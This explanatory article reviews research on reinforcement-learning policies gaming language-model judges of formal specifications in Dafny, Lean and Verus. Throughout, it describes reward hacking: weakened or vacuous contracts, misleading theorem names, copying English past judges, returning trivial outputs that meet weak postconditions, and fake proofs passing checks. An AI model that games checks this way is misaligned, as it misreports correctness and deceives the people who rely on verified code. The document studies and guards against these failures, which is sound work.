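# How models trained by reinforcement learning can fool language-model judges of formal specifications

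## How a language model is used to judge a formal specification

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do, called a formal specification, on every possible input and not only on those someone thought to test. A program called the verifier checks every step of the proof. Proofs take a lot of work to write. Published projects often have three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, according to Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Engineers have therefore mostly used formal verification for kernels, compilers, cryptography and similar code.

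Language models are now taking over much of this work, including writing the specifications. A user describes in ordinary language what a program should do, and this description is the requirement. A model turns the requirement into a formal specification, then writes code to meet it. The verifier can check the code against the specification, but it doesn't receive the requirement and so can't check whether the specification matches it. In many pipelines, a second language model, called a faithfulness judge, reads the requirement and the specification and answers whether they match. If that answer is used in training, it pushes the model being trained (the policy) towards specifications that the judge approves, which may not express the requirement correctly.

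### A sorting method that sorts nothing

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Above the body of each method the programmer writes a contract, which serves as the formal specification. Its `requires` clauses are preconditions, the facts about the input that the method may take for granted. Its `ensures` clauses are postconditions, the facts about the output that the method must guarantee. Here is a contract for the requirement "sort a list of integers", with a body that meets it:

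```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires that, for any two positions in the result, the earlier element is no larger than the later one. The body ignores its input and returns an empty list. Dafny correctly verifies it, because an empty list has no two positions that could be out of order. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with the same example, described in words.

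Dafny works backwards from the postcondition to the weakest precondition, the least that must be true before the body runs for the postcondition to be true afterwards (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025, *ATLAS*). It then uses an automatic solver, Z3, to check that the stated precondition implies the weakest one. For the body above, Dafny substitutes the empty list for `r`, so the postcondition becomes a claim about pairs of positions in a list of length zero, which is true whatever `s` was.

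One more line repairs the contract:

```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

A multiset is a collection in which order does not matter but the number of copies does. When `r` is the empty list, the new clause becomes "`s` has no elements", which is false for [3, 1], so Dafny rejects the body. The repaired contract takes much more work to satisfy than the broken one, because someone has to write a real sorting algorithm and the loop invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a loop) that the solver needs to verify it.

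Missing clauses of this kind are easy to overlook even in a short contract. *SpecRL* (2026) illustrates the two keywords with a method `Max` on an array of natural numbers, whose `ensures` clause requires the result to be at least as large as every element. A method that returned the sum of the array would also satisfy this clause. Bakšys and colleagues give a two-number `Max` with a second clause that requires the result to equal one of the inputs, which rules out wrong results such as the sum.

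### Faithful, too weak, too strong, vacuous

Each of these faults is a relation between two sets of input-output pairs. Let *R* be the set of pairs that the requirement allows, and *S* the set that the formal specification allows. A pair is in *S* if its output satisfies the postcondition for its input. It is also in *S* if its input violates the precondition, because the specification then allows any output. A program meets the specification when every pair it can produce is in *S*.

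The specification is faithful if *S* and *R* are the same set. It is too weak if *S* contains a pair that *R* does not, and too strong if *R* contains a pair that *S* does not. A specification can be both at once. It is vacuous if it holds for a trivial reason, typically because its preconditions contradict each other, in which case *S* contains every pair there is and any program at all will verify. The sorting contract can go wrong in each of these ways:

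| Contract for sorting | A pair that shows it (input → output) | Relation to the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| ordered | allows [3, 1] → [ ] | too weak |
| ordered, same multiset | none | faithful |
| strictly increasing, same multiset | forbids [1, 1] → [1, 1] | too strong |
| strictly increasing | allows [3, 1] → [ ], forbids [1, 1] → [1, 1] | too weak and too strong |
| ordered, same multiset, input of negative length | allows every pair | vacuous |

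The same vocabulary applies to Lean, a proof assistant in which users state and prove mathematical theorems. A theorem's hypotheses correspond to the precondition and its conclusion to the postcondition. If the hypotheses are contradictory, any conclusion follows from them, so the theorem is true but worthless.

Two of the papers use "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses. In *Verus-SpecGym*, a test environment for specifications of Rust programs, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) call a specification sound if everything it accepts is acceptable under the requirement (not too weak) and complete if it accepts everything the requirement does (not too strong). Bakšys and colleagues' soundness check tests whether the contract holds for a known correct output, which catches contracts that are too strong, and their completeness check tests whether it rules out other outputs, which catches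 contracts that are too weak. Agarwal and colleagues also count an input-output pair as accepted only if its input passes the precondition. An over-strict precondition therefore shrinks the accepted set, and an impossible one makes the specification "incomplete" even though every program verifies against it. Under the definitions above, such a specification counts as too weak, which better reflects what can go wrong when somebody relies on the proof.

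### Why anyone asks a language model

A verifier's approval is not evidence that a contract is faithful to its requirement. The benchmark of Amster and colleagues includes 182 Dafny programs in which someone deliberately changed the contract or the requirement so that the two disagree, and all 182 verify.

Tan ran into the same problem when he trained a model on Dafny tasks with fixed contracts. The reward was 1 for a program that verified, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and 0 if the model changed the contract. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan then read the outputs logged for five of the tasks. In one, the only postcondition was `result >= 0`, and the model had learned to return 0. In another, the contract contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the gain came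 from shortcuts like these, but they show that a model can exploit a weak contract without changing it.

Something other than the verifier has to compare the specification with the requirement. The obvious way is to check the specification against a reference that is already known to be right. *Re:Form* (2025), for example, defines a reward for generated specifications that are at least as strong as a ground-truth one, as judged by logical implication between the two. But an expert normally has to write or check a reference this reliable. Two hand-curated Lean benchmarks, Clever and Verina, contain only 161 and 189 problems, and Tan recalls that in one well-known mathematical project a team of experts spent a month translating the statement of a single key theorem into Lean. Running specifications on test cases, as Agarwal and colleagues do, takes less work but requires both the tests and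 a specification that a computer can execute.

The simplest judge, which Amster and colleagues use as their baseline, is a single call to a language model. The prompt contains the requirement, the formal text and any definitions needed to read it, and the model replies YES or NO. Each call takes little enough compute to repeat many thousands of times, and the method works for any language the model can read.

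Language-model judges are commonly used to validate formal specifications. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that trains models to write Lean specifications, compares that system with seven earlier projects, four of which use a judge somewhere in validation. The system is built around executable tests, and its row in the comparison table lists only proof and execution, but its acceptance criteria also include judges for what the tests do not cover. Among other things, these judges check whether the postcondition captures the problem and whether it merely restates an algorithm that solves it.

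### The reward and what it pays for

When a model writes the specification as well as the code and proof, the natural reward is 1 if the verifier passes the code and the judge approves the specification, and 0 otherwise. Without the judge, the model's best policy would be to write a specification that requires nothing and prove that the code meets it. The verifier is still needed because the judge assesses only the specification, so a faithful one would earn full reward even if the code were broken.

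Fix a particular specification. Let *p* be the probability that the policy's code and proof pass the verifier, and *a* the probability that the judge approves. If the judge looks only at the specification and the requirement, its verdict does not depend on how the proof went, and the expected reward is the product:

expected reward = *p* × *a*

Any program that meets the original specification also meets a weaker one, and some easier programs meet the weaker one too, so weakening the specification raises the chance of a proof from *p* to some *p′*. The chance of approval presumably falls from *a* to some *a′*. The expected reward rises whenever *p′a′* is larger than *pa*, that is, whenever the chance of approval falls by a smaller factor than the chance of a proof rises.

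A weak specification can yield a higher expected reward than a full one even if the judge usually rejects it. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy can prove a real sorting algorithm correct 30% of the time and the judge approves the full contract 95% of the time. The expected reward is 0.285. The policy can always prove a contract that only requires sorted output, by returning the empty list. If the judge approves that contract 40% of the time, the expected reward is 0.40.

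The break-even point falls as the task gets harder. With a 30% chance of proof, the judge must approve the empty-list contract less than 28.5% of the time. With a 2% chance, the limit is 1.9%. A 2% chance of proof is plausible, since Tan's model earned an average reward of 0.022 on tasks with fixed contracts before training, so it can have verified at most 2.2% of them. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of unfaithful specifications it accepts, is therefore what matters under this kind of reward, and the tolerable rate is lowest on tasks where the policy is least able to prove its code against a faithful specification.

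The product also pushes the model towards specifications that are too weak rather than too strong. A specification that is too strong is harder or impossible to prove, so the verifier's factor already penalizes it.

Postconditions can weaken even without reinforcement learning. Bakšys and colleagues built a data pipeline in which a model revises a contract until it passes various checks, and they observed that repeated corrections made the postconditions progressively weaker. To address this, they tested each contract against known input-output pairs, checking that it accepted the correct output and rejected altered ones. They also froze the contract before a model wrote the implementation, so that this later stage could add postconditions but not remove any. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) goes further by giving the policy a ready-made specification, having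 it write the code and proofs, and checking that it returns the specification unchanged. This prevents the policy from weakening the specification, but it does not help with the `result >= 0` problem and requires somebody to have already written the specification.

Published systems often depart from the simple two-condition reward. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to translate mathematical problems into Lean. It gives a reward of 1 if Lean compiles the theorem statement and a judge finds it consistent with the original problem, and it requires no proof. Wang and colleagues also leave proofs out of training, and require the model's output to compile, pass tests and satisfy the judges. In such systems *p* is the chance of passing the mechanical checks. The arithmetic is the same, but the model has less to gain from weakening a statement, because a hard theorem may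 compile about as readily as an easy one.

### How the reward changes the policy

Most of this work trains the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, say eight, and each receives a reward. GRPO computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two answers that earned 1 get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. If fewer answers earned 1, each of them would get a larger advantage. The update then makes every token somewhat more probable in answers with positive advantages and somewhat less probable in those with negative advantages, with a cap on how far one step can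 move the policy. Many versions also penalize drifting away from the starting model, but Tan omits this penalty, as do Huang and colleagues.

This calculation does not distinguish correct rewards from ones the judge gave by mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts an empty-list contract, that contract gets the same advantage as a correct one in the same group.

If all answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This is a practical problem when the task is hard. Wang and colleagues, whose models solved only 10.1% and 18.7% of the specification tasks in a single attempt before reinforcement learning, replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a staged one. An answer that fails to compile gets 0.1, one that fails at the last stage, overall quality, gets 0.4, and only an answer that passes every stage gets 1.

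Partial credit needs care because GRPO reinforces any answer that scores above its group's average, even a bad answer if the others are worse. Wang and colleagues gave 0.1 to specifications that merely restate the computation. They replayed the training data and found that a value of 0.3 would have given such specifications a positive advantage in groups where no answer passed, so the policy would have learned to write them.

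### Judge as filter, judge as reward

A judge can also be used outside the training loop, to filter a large set of model-written specifications so that developers train only on the approved ones. Tan did this after discovering the weak contracts. He had Claude Opus 4.5 score every Dafny task in a larger collection from 0 to 3 for faithfulness, and also for difficulty and for how much of the solution the contract gave away. He kept 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks. A new training run on them reached a best held-out reward of 0.247, well below the earlier 0.581. The task pool had also changed, so the difference does not measure how much of the first result was exploitation.

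The same judge does more damage as a reward than as a filter. Suppose it accepts 90% of faithful specifications and 10% of unfaithful ones, and is given 500 of each. It accepts 450 faithful specifications and 50 unfaithful ones. When the judge is used as a filter, a tenth of the resulting dataset is wrong, but that fraction doesn't grow. A reward marks the 50 unfaithful specifications as successes, so the next thousand candidates will include more like them. If the 50 share a feature that is easy to produce, the policy will learn to produce it, and the 10% error rate measured on the original candidates will no longer hold for the new ones.

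There is little difference between using a judge to filter data and using it as a reward. Huang and colleagues based their reward on an earlier project's data filter, with the same two checks in the same order. A filter also acts somewhat like a reward once its output goes back into the generator. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) never updates its model's weights, but it puts approved programs into the prompt as examples for the next round. The paper still warns that a flawed specification that gets through can have a snowballing effect.

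Judge hacking occurs when training raises the judge's approval rate without improving true correctness. Detecting it requires comparing the approval rate with a gold check, a trusted measure of correctness that plays no part in the reward, such as hidden tests or expert review. Wang and colleagues use the same acceptance criteria for filtering, reward and evaluation, so a blind spot in their judges would raise both the training reward and the test score. Two of them therefore read 100 specifications that the trained models had produced and the criteria had accepted, and found that 90 were correct.

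A judge can approve an unfaithful specification for several reasons. The specification's names and comments can describe the right property while the formula states a weaker one. For example, a predicate called `IsSortedCopy` might compare only lengths. The specification can also state many things that are true of a correct program but omit the one clause that matters. If the requirement is ambiguous, the specification can use whichever reading is easiest to prove, which leaves the judge with no clear mistake to object to.

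## FormaRL and later Lean formalizers trained on a judge's verdict

Autoformalization means translating a mathematical problem from ordinary language into a formal statement, and a formalizer is a model that does this. FormaRL, which Huang and colleagues built to train formalizers, doesn't require proofs. Lean accepts the keyword `sorry` in place of a proof, so a well-formed statement compiles whether or not it is true. The judge is therefore the only check on what the statement means, and if a policy can learn to fool a judge, it should be able to do so here.

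### What FormaRL rewards

When the formalizer's statement compiles, Huang and colleagues strip out its comments and give it to the judge along with the original problem. They prompt the judge, a large general-purpose model called DeepSeek-V3, to check whether the two versions have exactly the same conditions and conclusions, and to reject anything empty or oddly formatted. A reply with no readable verdict counts as a rejection.

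The training set has 859 problems: 488 from miniF2F, a collection of school and competition mathematics, and 371 from ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. Both collections come with Lean translations written by people, but FormaRL doesn't use them. Training makes three passes over the problems and samples four answers to each problem per pass, or about 10,300 answers.

To test the result on unfamiliar material, the team randomly set aside 1,000 problems from uproof, its collection of 5,273 proof problems from 14 textbooks. With one attempt per problem, a formalizer based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small programming model, passed both checks on 2.4% of them before training and 9.6% after. The same model trained the ordinary way, by imitating 25,200 translations from the Lean Workbook dataset, reached 7.5%. FormaRL raised the pass rate on ProofNet from 4.04% to 26.15%, or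 from 15 problems to 97, but the model had trained on those problems. All of these scores come from a weaker judge than the one used in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Most of the improvement on uproof came from writing Lean that compiles. The share of statements that compiled rose from 3.7% to 18.6%, while the judge's approval rate among those statements fell from 65% to 52%. The policy can't have raised its compile rate by fooling the judge. However, statements from the model trained by imitation compiled slightly more often than FormaRL's, so FormaRL's lead over that model depends entirely on the judge's verdicts.

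### A judge's error rate over eight attempts

Huang and colleagues measured each judge's recall and specificity. Recall is the share of correct translations the judge accepts, which they estimated from the human translations in the two datasets. Specificity is the share of wrong translations it rejects, so the false-positive rate is 100% minus specificity. To get wrong translations, they asked a language model to introduce errors into correct ones by adding, removing or changing a condition or conclusion.

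DeepSeek-V3 had a recall of 88.52% on miniF2F and 76.82% on ProofNet, with specificities of 98.57% and 93.53%. Qwen2.5-7B had similar recall, at 87.29% and 78.59%. Its specificity was 92.22% on miniF2F but only 79.68% on ProofNet, where it accepted about one in five of the damaged undergraduate statements.

A false-positive rate like this gets much worse when the judge has several candidates to choose from. Suppose a formalizer writes eight translations of a problem, all wrong, and a pipeline keeps any that Qwen2.5-7B accepts. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it rejects all eight is

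0.9222⁸ ≈ 52% on miniF2F, and 0.7968⁸ ≈ 16% on ProofNet.

So on ProofNet there is an 84% chance that the judge accepts at least one wrong translation. The independence assumption probably makes this figure too high, since eight translations by the same model will often share a mistake that the judge either always catches or always misses. But the calculation explains why Huang and colleagues, when they evaluate a formalizer, have the judge check only the first candidate that compiles instead of letting it choose among candidates.

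This precaution protects the test scores but not the training. During training, each of the four sampled answers goes to the judge if it compiles. If all four compile but are wrong, DeepSeek-V3 has a 23% chance of accepting at least one, based on its specificity on ProofNet. If it accepts exactly one, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of about +1.7 because it is the only success in its group.

### Training with only one of the checks

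Huang and colleagues also trained formalizers with one half of the reward missing, and both runs ended in reward hacking.

When trained without the judge, the model soon wrote the same trivial statement for every problem. In the paper's example, a theorem named `realPartConstantImpliesConstant` states only `False`, a proposition that cannot be proved. It compiles with `sorry` in place of the proof, as did every other statement the model wrote for ProofNet, but the judge accepted none of them. The theorem's name sounds relevant, but it refers to the real part of a function, while the original problem is about the imaginary part.

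When the reward didn't include the compiler check, the policy learned to copy sentences from the original problem into its answer instead of translating them into Lean. The judge approved 74.66% of these answers, the highest rate in the experiment, although only 0.27% (one out of 371) compiled. With both checks in the reward, the judge approved 57.14% of the answers, counting those that didn't compile. The judge's prompt includes an instruction to reject odd formatting, which should cover plain English in place of Lean, but the instruction didn't prevent these approvals.

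The compiler blocks this trick because English sentences aren't valid Lean. It doesn't block milder versions that put the English inside valid Lean, for example in comments or in the names of theorems and hypotheses. Stripping comments still leaves the names.

### Did the full reward lead to judge hacking?

Huang and colleagues concluded that the model trained with FormaRL had not learned to exploit the judge, Qwen2.5-7B. They checked 100 samples from each of two formalizers by hand and compared the results with the judge's approval rate, counting only statements that compiled. The judge's rate exceeded the manual rate by 11.6 percentage points for the FormaRL model (50.4% against 38.8%) and by 12.4 points for RAutoformalizer, an existing formalizer trained without this reward (37.4% against 25.0%). If the FormaRL model had learned to exploit the judge, its gap should have been wider than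 RAutoformalizer's.

The samples are too small to be strong evidence. Even if all 100 statements from each model counted, the margin of error on the difference between the two manual rates would be about ±13 points, so judge hacking could have widened the gap by ten points without being detected. The real sample was probably smaller, because no whole number out of 100 gives 38.8%.

It is also unclear where the judge's percentages come from. They exactly equal the share of uproof problems that passed both checks divided by the share that compiled, with up to 16 attempts per problem (33.6/66.7 and 24.4/65.2). If that is their source, the judge and the human readers did not assess the same statements. RAutoformalizer is also a different model, so the comparison isn't a before-and-after test of the same policy.

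The paper also used different judges for training and evaluation, DeepSeek-V3 for the first and Qwen2.5-7B for the second. A trick that works on DeepSeek-V3 but not on Qwen2.5-7B would lower the approval rate in this test, not raise it. Another experiment scored a second FormaRL model, based on DeepSeek-Math-7B, with three judges. On uproof the model beat RAutoformalizer by 2.4 points according to Qwen2.5-7B, 1.1 according to GPT-4o and 0.3 according to DeepSeek-V3. The gain was smallest with the training judge, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the policy had learned that judge's weaknesses. But the small gain also weakens the headline result, because 0.3 points is three problems in a thousand. On ProofNet the advantage held up better across the judges, at 12.1, 10.5 and 9.2 points in the same order.

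Judge hacking is most likely in a run that the manual check apparently left out. In that run, Huang and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, so the same weak model both rewarded and graded the policy. With one attempt per problem on uproof, this policy scored 11.7%, compared with 9.6% for the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3. With 16 attempts it scored lower, 31.3% against 33.6%, even though far more of its statements compiled. Without human labels, we can't know how much of the 11.7% reflects correct formalizations.

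Training was also short. Training can reinforce a trick only after the model has written it by chance and been rewarded for it. Few of the 10,300 answers can have earned a reward early on, when under 7% of the base model's ProofNet statements compiled. These results rule out a collapse like the ones in the one-check runs, but they are weak evidence about anything subtler.

### A theorem with an impossible hypothesis

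To show what the full reward produces, Huang and colleagues print one statement from the trained formalizer. The problem supposes that a function *f* is holomorphic (differentiable in the complex sense) on an open set, and asks for a proof that if the imaginary part of *f* is constant, then *f* is constant. Slightly abbreviated, the translation is:

```
theorem prove_f_is_constant {f : ℂ → ℂ}
  (h_f_holomorphic : ∀ z, ∀ U : Set ℂ, IsOpen U ∧ (...))
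  (h_im_constant : ∀ z w, f z = f w → Im (f z) = Im (f w)) :
  ∀ z1 z2, f z1 = f z2 := sorry
```

The names of the two hypotheses match the two conditions in the problem, but the formulas don't.

The hypothesis `h_f_holomorphic` begins "for every set *U* of complex numbers, *U* is open, and ...". A set is open if every point in it has some room around it that is also in the set, so a set with only one point is not open. The hypothesis is therefore false for every function *f*, which makes the theorem vacuous. The theorem would still be true if it concluded that *f* is not constant.

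The theorem has "and" (∧) where "implies" (→) belongs, but changing that symbol alone doesn't make it correct. The part replaced by dots requires a number *L* such that f(z1) − f(z2) = L(z1 − z2) for all points z1 and z2 in *U*. When *U* is the whole plane, which is an open set, *f* must have the form Lz + c, and most holomorphic functions don't.

The hypothesis `h_im_constant` adds nothing, because it is true of every function. It requires only that whenever *f* takes the same value at two points, the imaginary parts of those values are also the same. With the symbol corrected, the function f(z) = z satisfies both hypotheses and isn't constant, so the repaired theorem is false. The original is provable only because its first hypothesis cannot be satisfied.

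A faithful hypothesis would have been short. ProofNet's translation of the companion exercise about the real part assumes that the set Ω is open (`IsOpen Ω`) and that *f* is differentiable on it (`DifferentiableOn ℂ f Ω`).

The paper reports success rates for the whole test set but not the judge's verdict on this statement, so it can't be cited as one that fooled the judge. The statement may not compile, because Lean's mathematics library calls the imaginary part `Complex.im`, not `Im`. The example does show that a policy trained on both checks still writes vacuous theorems with accurate-sounding names. Other researchers have tested directly whether such names sway a judge.

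### CriticLean: training the judge

One response to an unreliable judge is to train a better one. In *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,000 expert-labelled Lean statements, half of them correct, and used GRPO to train judges on them. A judge earned 1 if its verdict matched the expert's label and its reply had the right format, and 0 otherwise. This reward avoids FormaRL's problem because nothing the judge writes can change a label that was fixed before training.

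They tested judges on another 500 statements, again half correct. Most of the incorrect ones compiled but human reviewers had found them unfaithful, and the other 50 didn't compile. Qwen2.5-7B rejected only 32% of the incorrect statements on this test, compared with 80% to 92% in FormaRL's evaluation.

| Judge | Wrong statements in the test | Rejected | Chance of rejecting eight out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
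| Qwen2.5-7B | damaged miniF2F statements (Huang and colleagues) | 92.2% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | damaged ProofNet statements (Huang and colleagues) | 79.7% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | faulty translations (Peng and colleagues) | 32.0% | 0.01% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | faulty translations (Peng and colleagues) | 82.8% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B after critic training | faulty translations (Peng and colleagues) | 85.6% | 29% |

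The two tests use different prompts and problems, but the drop most likely comes from the kind of error in each. A model told to damage a correct statement tends to drop a condition or reverse a conclusion, which is fairly easy to spot. A formalizer's mistakes look plausible because it was trying to get the statement right. A policy in training makes this second kind of error, so FormaRL's figures probably overstate how reliable its judges were.

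Critic training mostly made the judges stricter. After training, Qwen3-32B rejected 85.6% of wrong statements, up from 75.2%, but it also accepted fewer correct ones (88.4%, down from 96.0%), so its overall accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. The older Qwen2.5-32B rejected 83.6% of wrong statements, up from 54.4%, while its accuracy fell slightly. Strictness is still useful when a judge's verdicts serve as rewards, because the false-positive rate matters most there.

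Peng and colleagues used the critic to filter a formalizer's output, not to reward the formalizer. An existing formalizer translates a problem up to 200 times, stopping when a translation compiles and the critic accepts it. On 50 competition problems checked by hand, 38% of the translations were correct with a single attempt, 54% when the formalizer retried until the statement compiled in Lean, and 84% when it retried until the critic also accepted the statement.

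The gain from 54% to 84% is about what would be expected from the critic's error rates. The trained 14-billion-parameter critic accepts 91.6% of correct statements and 22% of wrong ones. If 54% of compiling statements are correct, then about 49% are correct and accepted (0.54 × 0.916) and about 10% are wrong and accepted (0.46 × 0.22), so about 83% of accepted statements are correct.

By the same arithmetic, the critic's acceptances are much less reliable on hard problems. If 5% of the compiling translations of a problem are correct, the first one the critic accepts is correct 18% of the time. Retrying doesn't help, because each new attempt is another chance for the critic to accept a wrong translation. In a trial on 500 problems, the critic had accepted a translation for 170 after ten attempts and for 264 after 200. The 94 later acceptances came from problems on which the formalizer had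 already failed at least ten times, so one would expect errors to be most common among them.

The filtered dataset has 285,957 statements. In human checks, accuracy ranged from 69% to 100% depending on the source of the problems, and was 73% for the competition forum that supplied 70% of the statements. Weighting each source by its size gives about 77%, so roughly 65,000 statements would be wrong. The true number may be lower, because it isn't clear whether these checks came before or after a final pass by a stronger critic. Peng and colleagues expect that pass to remove about three quarters of the remaining errors. They call their standard strict and report that 84% of a sample of 50 Lean Workbook statements were accurate under it.

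### ReForm: the trained judge as a reward

*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used CriticLean-14B, the 14-billion-parameter version of the critic, to reward a formalizer, which Peng and colleagues had not done. *ReForm* is a different project from *Re:Form*.

Their formalizer writes a statement, writes a critique comparing it with the problem, and revises the statement until its own critique lists no errors. The final statement earns a reward of 1 if it compiles and CriticLean-14B judges it faithful. Each critique also earns 1 if Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, judges it accurate.

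Paying for critiques could encourage the policy to write more of them just to collect the rewards. The training method limits this by capping what any round can be worth. The return for round *t* is

G(t) = clip(r(t) + γ·G(t+1)),

where r(t) is the reward for that round's critique, γ is a discount of at most 1, and "clip" cuts the total back to the range of a single reward. A round with an accurate critique and a successful ending is therefore worth 1, not 2. When the team removed the cap, scores fell on all four benchmarks.

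The model first learned the format from about 447,000 worked examples generated by Qwen3-235B. Reinforcement learning then used 2,048 problems, 16 samples per problem and 400 updates, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The average reward rose from 0.30 to 0.47.

Chen and colleagues built ConsistencyCheck, a set of 859 expert-labeled statements from miniF2F and ProofNet, to find out how far they could trust the judges. Two annotators read each statement independently, and a third, more senior annotator settled disagreements. They found errors in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written translations and 38.5% of ProofNet's. In one ProofNet item, the constant √11 in a polynomial had become 11, and "degree at most 80" had become "degree less than 80".

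These error rates change the meaning of FormaRL's recall figures, which counted every human translation as correct. If the version of ProofNet that Huang and colleagues used has the same share of errors, a perfect judge would have accepted only 61.5% of its statements. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 76.82%, so at least 15 percentage points of its apparent recall would be mistakes, and it would have accepted at least about 40% of the wrong human translations. It accepted 6.5% of deliberately damaged statements.

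Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate judge on ConsistencyCheck, at 85.8%. Qwen3-235B reached 82.9%, and CriticLean-14B, a specialized critic, reached 79.1%. Chen and colleagues used CriticLean-14B for training because it was more efficient. Its accuracy, precision and recall together imply that it accepted about a third of the unfaithful statements.

A policy trained on this judge had room to exploit it. The paper reports no gaming, and it includes a human check of the smaller trained model, ReForm-8B, on two of its four benchmarks:

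| Share of ReForm-8B's statements accepted by | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 86.1% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, the main evaluation judge | 87.7% | 65.6% |
| CriticLean-14B, the training judge | 92.2% | 69.4% |

On miniF2F, the training judge, CriticLean-14B, accepted 6.1 percentage points more than the experts did, a difference of about 15 of the 244 problems. On ProofNet, the two rates were equal. The judge's errors there could have cancelled out, but a policy that had learned to fool the judge would raise the judge's approval rate above the experts'.

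The miniF2F gap probably arises because CriticLean-14B, the training judge, is more lenient in general. On miniF2F it also scores an 8-billion-parameter Goedel formalizer, which wasn't trained in this experiment, 5.8 points higher than Qwen3-235B does, compared with 4.5 points for ReForm-8B. Across all four benchmarks the gap is larger for ReForm-8B, at 6.0 points against 2.8, but much of that difference comes from a set of 30 competition problems where CriticLean-14B's verdict changed on four. For the 32-billion-parameter ReForm model, the two judges differ by only half a point on average.

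The policy had learned from both judges, since CriticLean-14B supplied the final reward and Qwen3-235B generated the worked examples and rewarded the critiques. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe CriticLean-14B as independent and use the agreement between the two judges as evidence that the improvement is real. They also argue that the gains, one of which is 2.5 standard deviations, are too large for the judges' error rate to explain, but that calculation treats the errors as random. If a policy has learned to make the mistakes that a judge overlooks, the errors all raise the score, and testing on more problems won't average them out.

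The human check is therefore the most important evidence in the paper. It shows that ReForm-8B is a good formalizer, but not how much of the improvement during reinforcement learning was real, because the experts labelled only the finished model's statements. As scored by Qwen3-235B, reinforcement learning added 2.5 points on miniF2F and 3.3 on ProofNet. The gains were larger on the two benchmarks that the experts didn't check, at 7.9 points on university competition problems and 16.7 on the 30-problem set.

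### Formalizers and judges in 2026

Newer projects have reused these judges or tried to replace them. *FormalEvolve* (2026) uses CriticLean-14B as the judge in an evolutionary search that generates many candidate statements for each problem. The search doesn't update any weights, but it has the same weakness as picking the best of eight because it keeps the statements the judge approves.

*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) replaces the judge's verdict with a similarity score. A second model translates the Lean statement back into English, and the reward is the similarity between numerical representations of this translation and the original problem. Training raised the average similarity by 0.156 on held-out problems, but since similarity was also the reward, this doesn't establish that the statements became more faithful. The score may also miss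 errors like the one in ProofNet, since "at most 80" and "less than 80" are very similar phrases.

Other work tries to make the verdict more reliable. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) counts a translation as faithful only if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both accept it. A Lean expert reviewed 138 such translations and scored three below the threshold for faithfulness. This error rate is far lower than that of any single judge in CriticLean or ReForm, but no policy had trained against this pair of judges. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) also uses two judges from different model families, and a model from a third family as a check.

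Giving the judge more information has helped less. *ProofPatch* (2026) measured a judge that was right about 84.5% of statements and flagged 87.2% of the unfaithful ones. The researchers then added formal evidence to its prompt, meaning facts about a statement that Lean had checked, and accuracy was 84.0%. Flags based on this evidence were usually correct, but there were few of them, and the judge had already caught most of the same statements. The strictest setting produced only 47 flags, and letting these overrule the judge raised the share of unfaithful statements caught to 87.8%.

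*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) gives this year's clearest report of reward hacking in Lean training. It describes a model that learned to write fake proofs that passed the existing checks. The developers wrote a parser to detect the cheating constructions, repaired the reward, and resumed training from step 80. By step 100, the model trained with the original reward was already good at producing fakes, while the repaired run produced a higher share of valid proofs. So a policy can learn to exploit even a mechanical check within about 100 steps, a quarter of the length of ReForm's training. The developers could repair the reward because a program can search for the constructions in a fake proof, whereas an unfaithful statement may be ordinary Lean.

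## AlphaVerus and the effect of weak specifications in training data

The fake proofs in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* came from reinforcement learning. In December 2024, Aggarwal and colleagues had encountered similar cheating in AlphaVerus, which never updates its model's weights. If a cheating program enters the examples that AlphaVerus reuses, the model can copy it, and this copying is enough to produce behavior very similar to reward hacking.

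### Translating Dafny programs into Verus

Verus is a verifier for the programming language Rust. When Aggarwal and colleagues built AlphaVerus, fewer than ten public code repositories used Verus, so there was almost nothing to train a model on. Dafny is older and has more code, so they took 562 Dafny programs from the DafnyBench benchmark. They had the openly available model Llama 3.1 70B translate each program into Verus, including its contract and proof. At the start, the model had only a summary of Verus syntax and five example programs.

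For each Dafny program, the model writes 256 candidate translations and Verus checks them all. Any that verify go on to the filters. If none does, the system takes the candidates that are at least valid Verus syntax and tries to repair them by tree search. Each node of the tree is a program with its error messages, and the model expands a node by writing corrected versions. The search favours programs with a high score:

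score = (verified functions − 0.1 × errors − 0.03 × warnings) / all functions

A program with two verified functions, one unverified function and one error scores 1.9/3, or about 0.63. The search stops when a program verifies or after eight levels of corrections.

A model can raise this score by weakening a postcondition as well as by improving the proof. The prompts forbid changes to the contract, except for limits on input size that keep Rust's fixed-size integers from overflowing. But the model can ignore a prompt, so the filters have to catch any forbidden changes.

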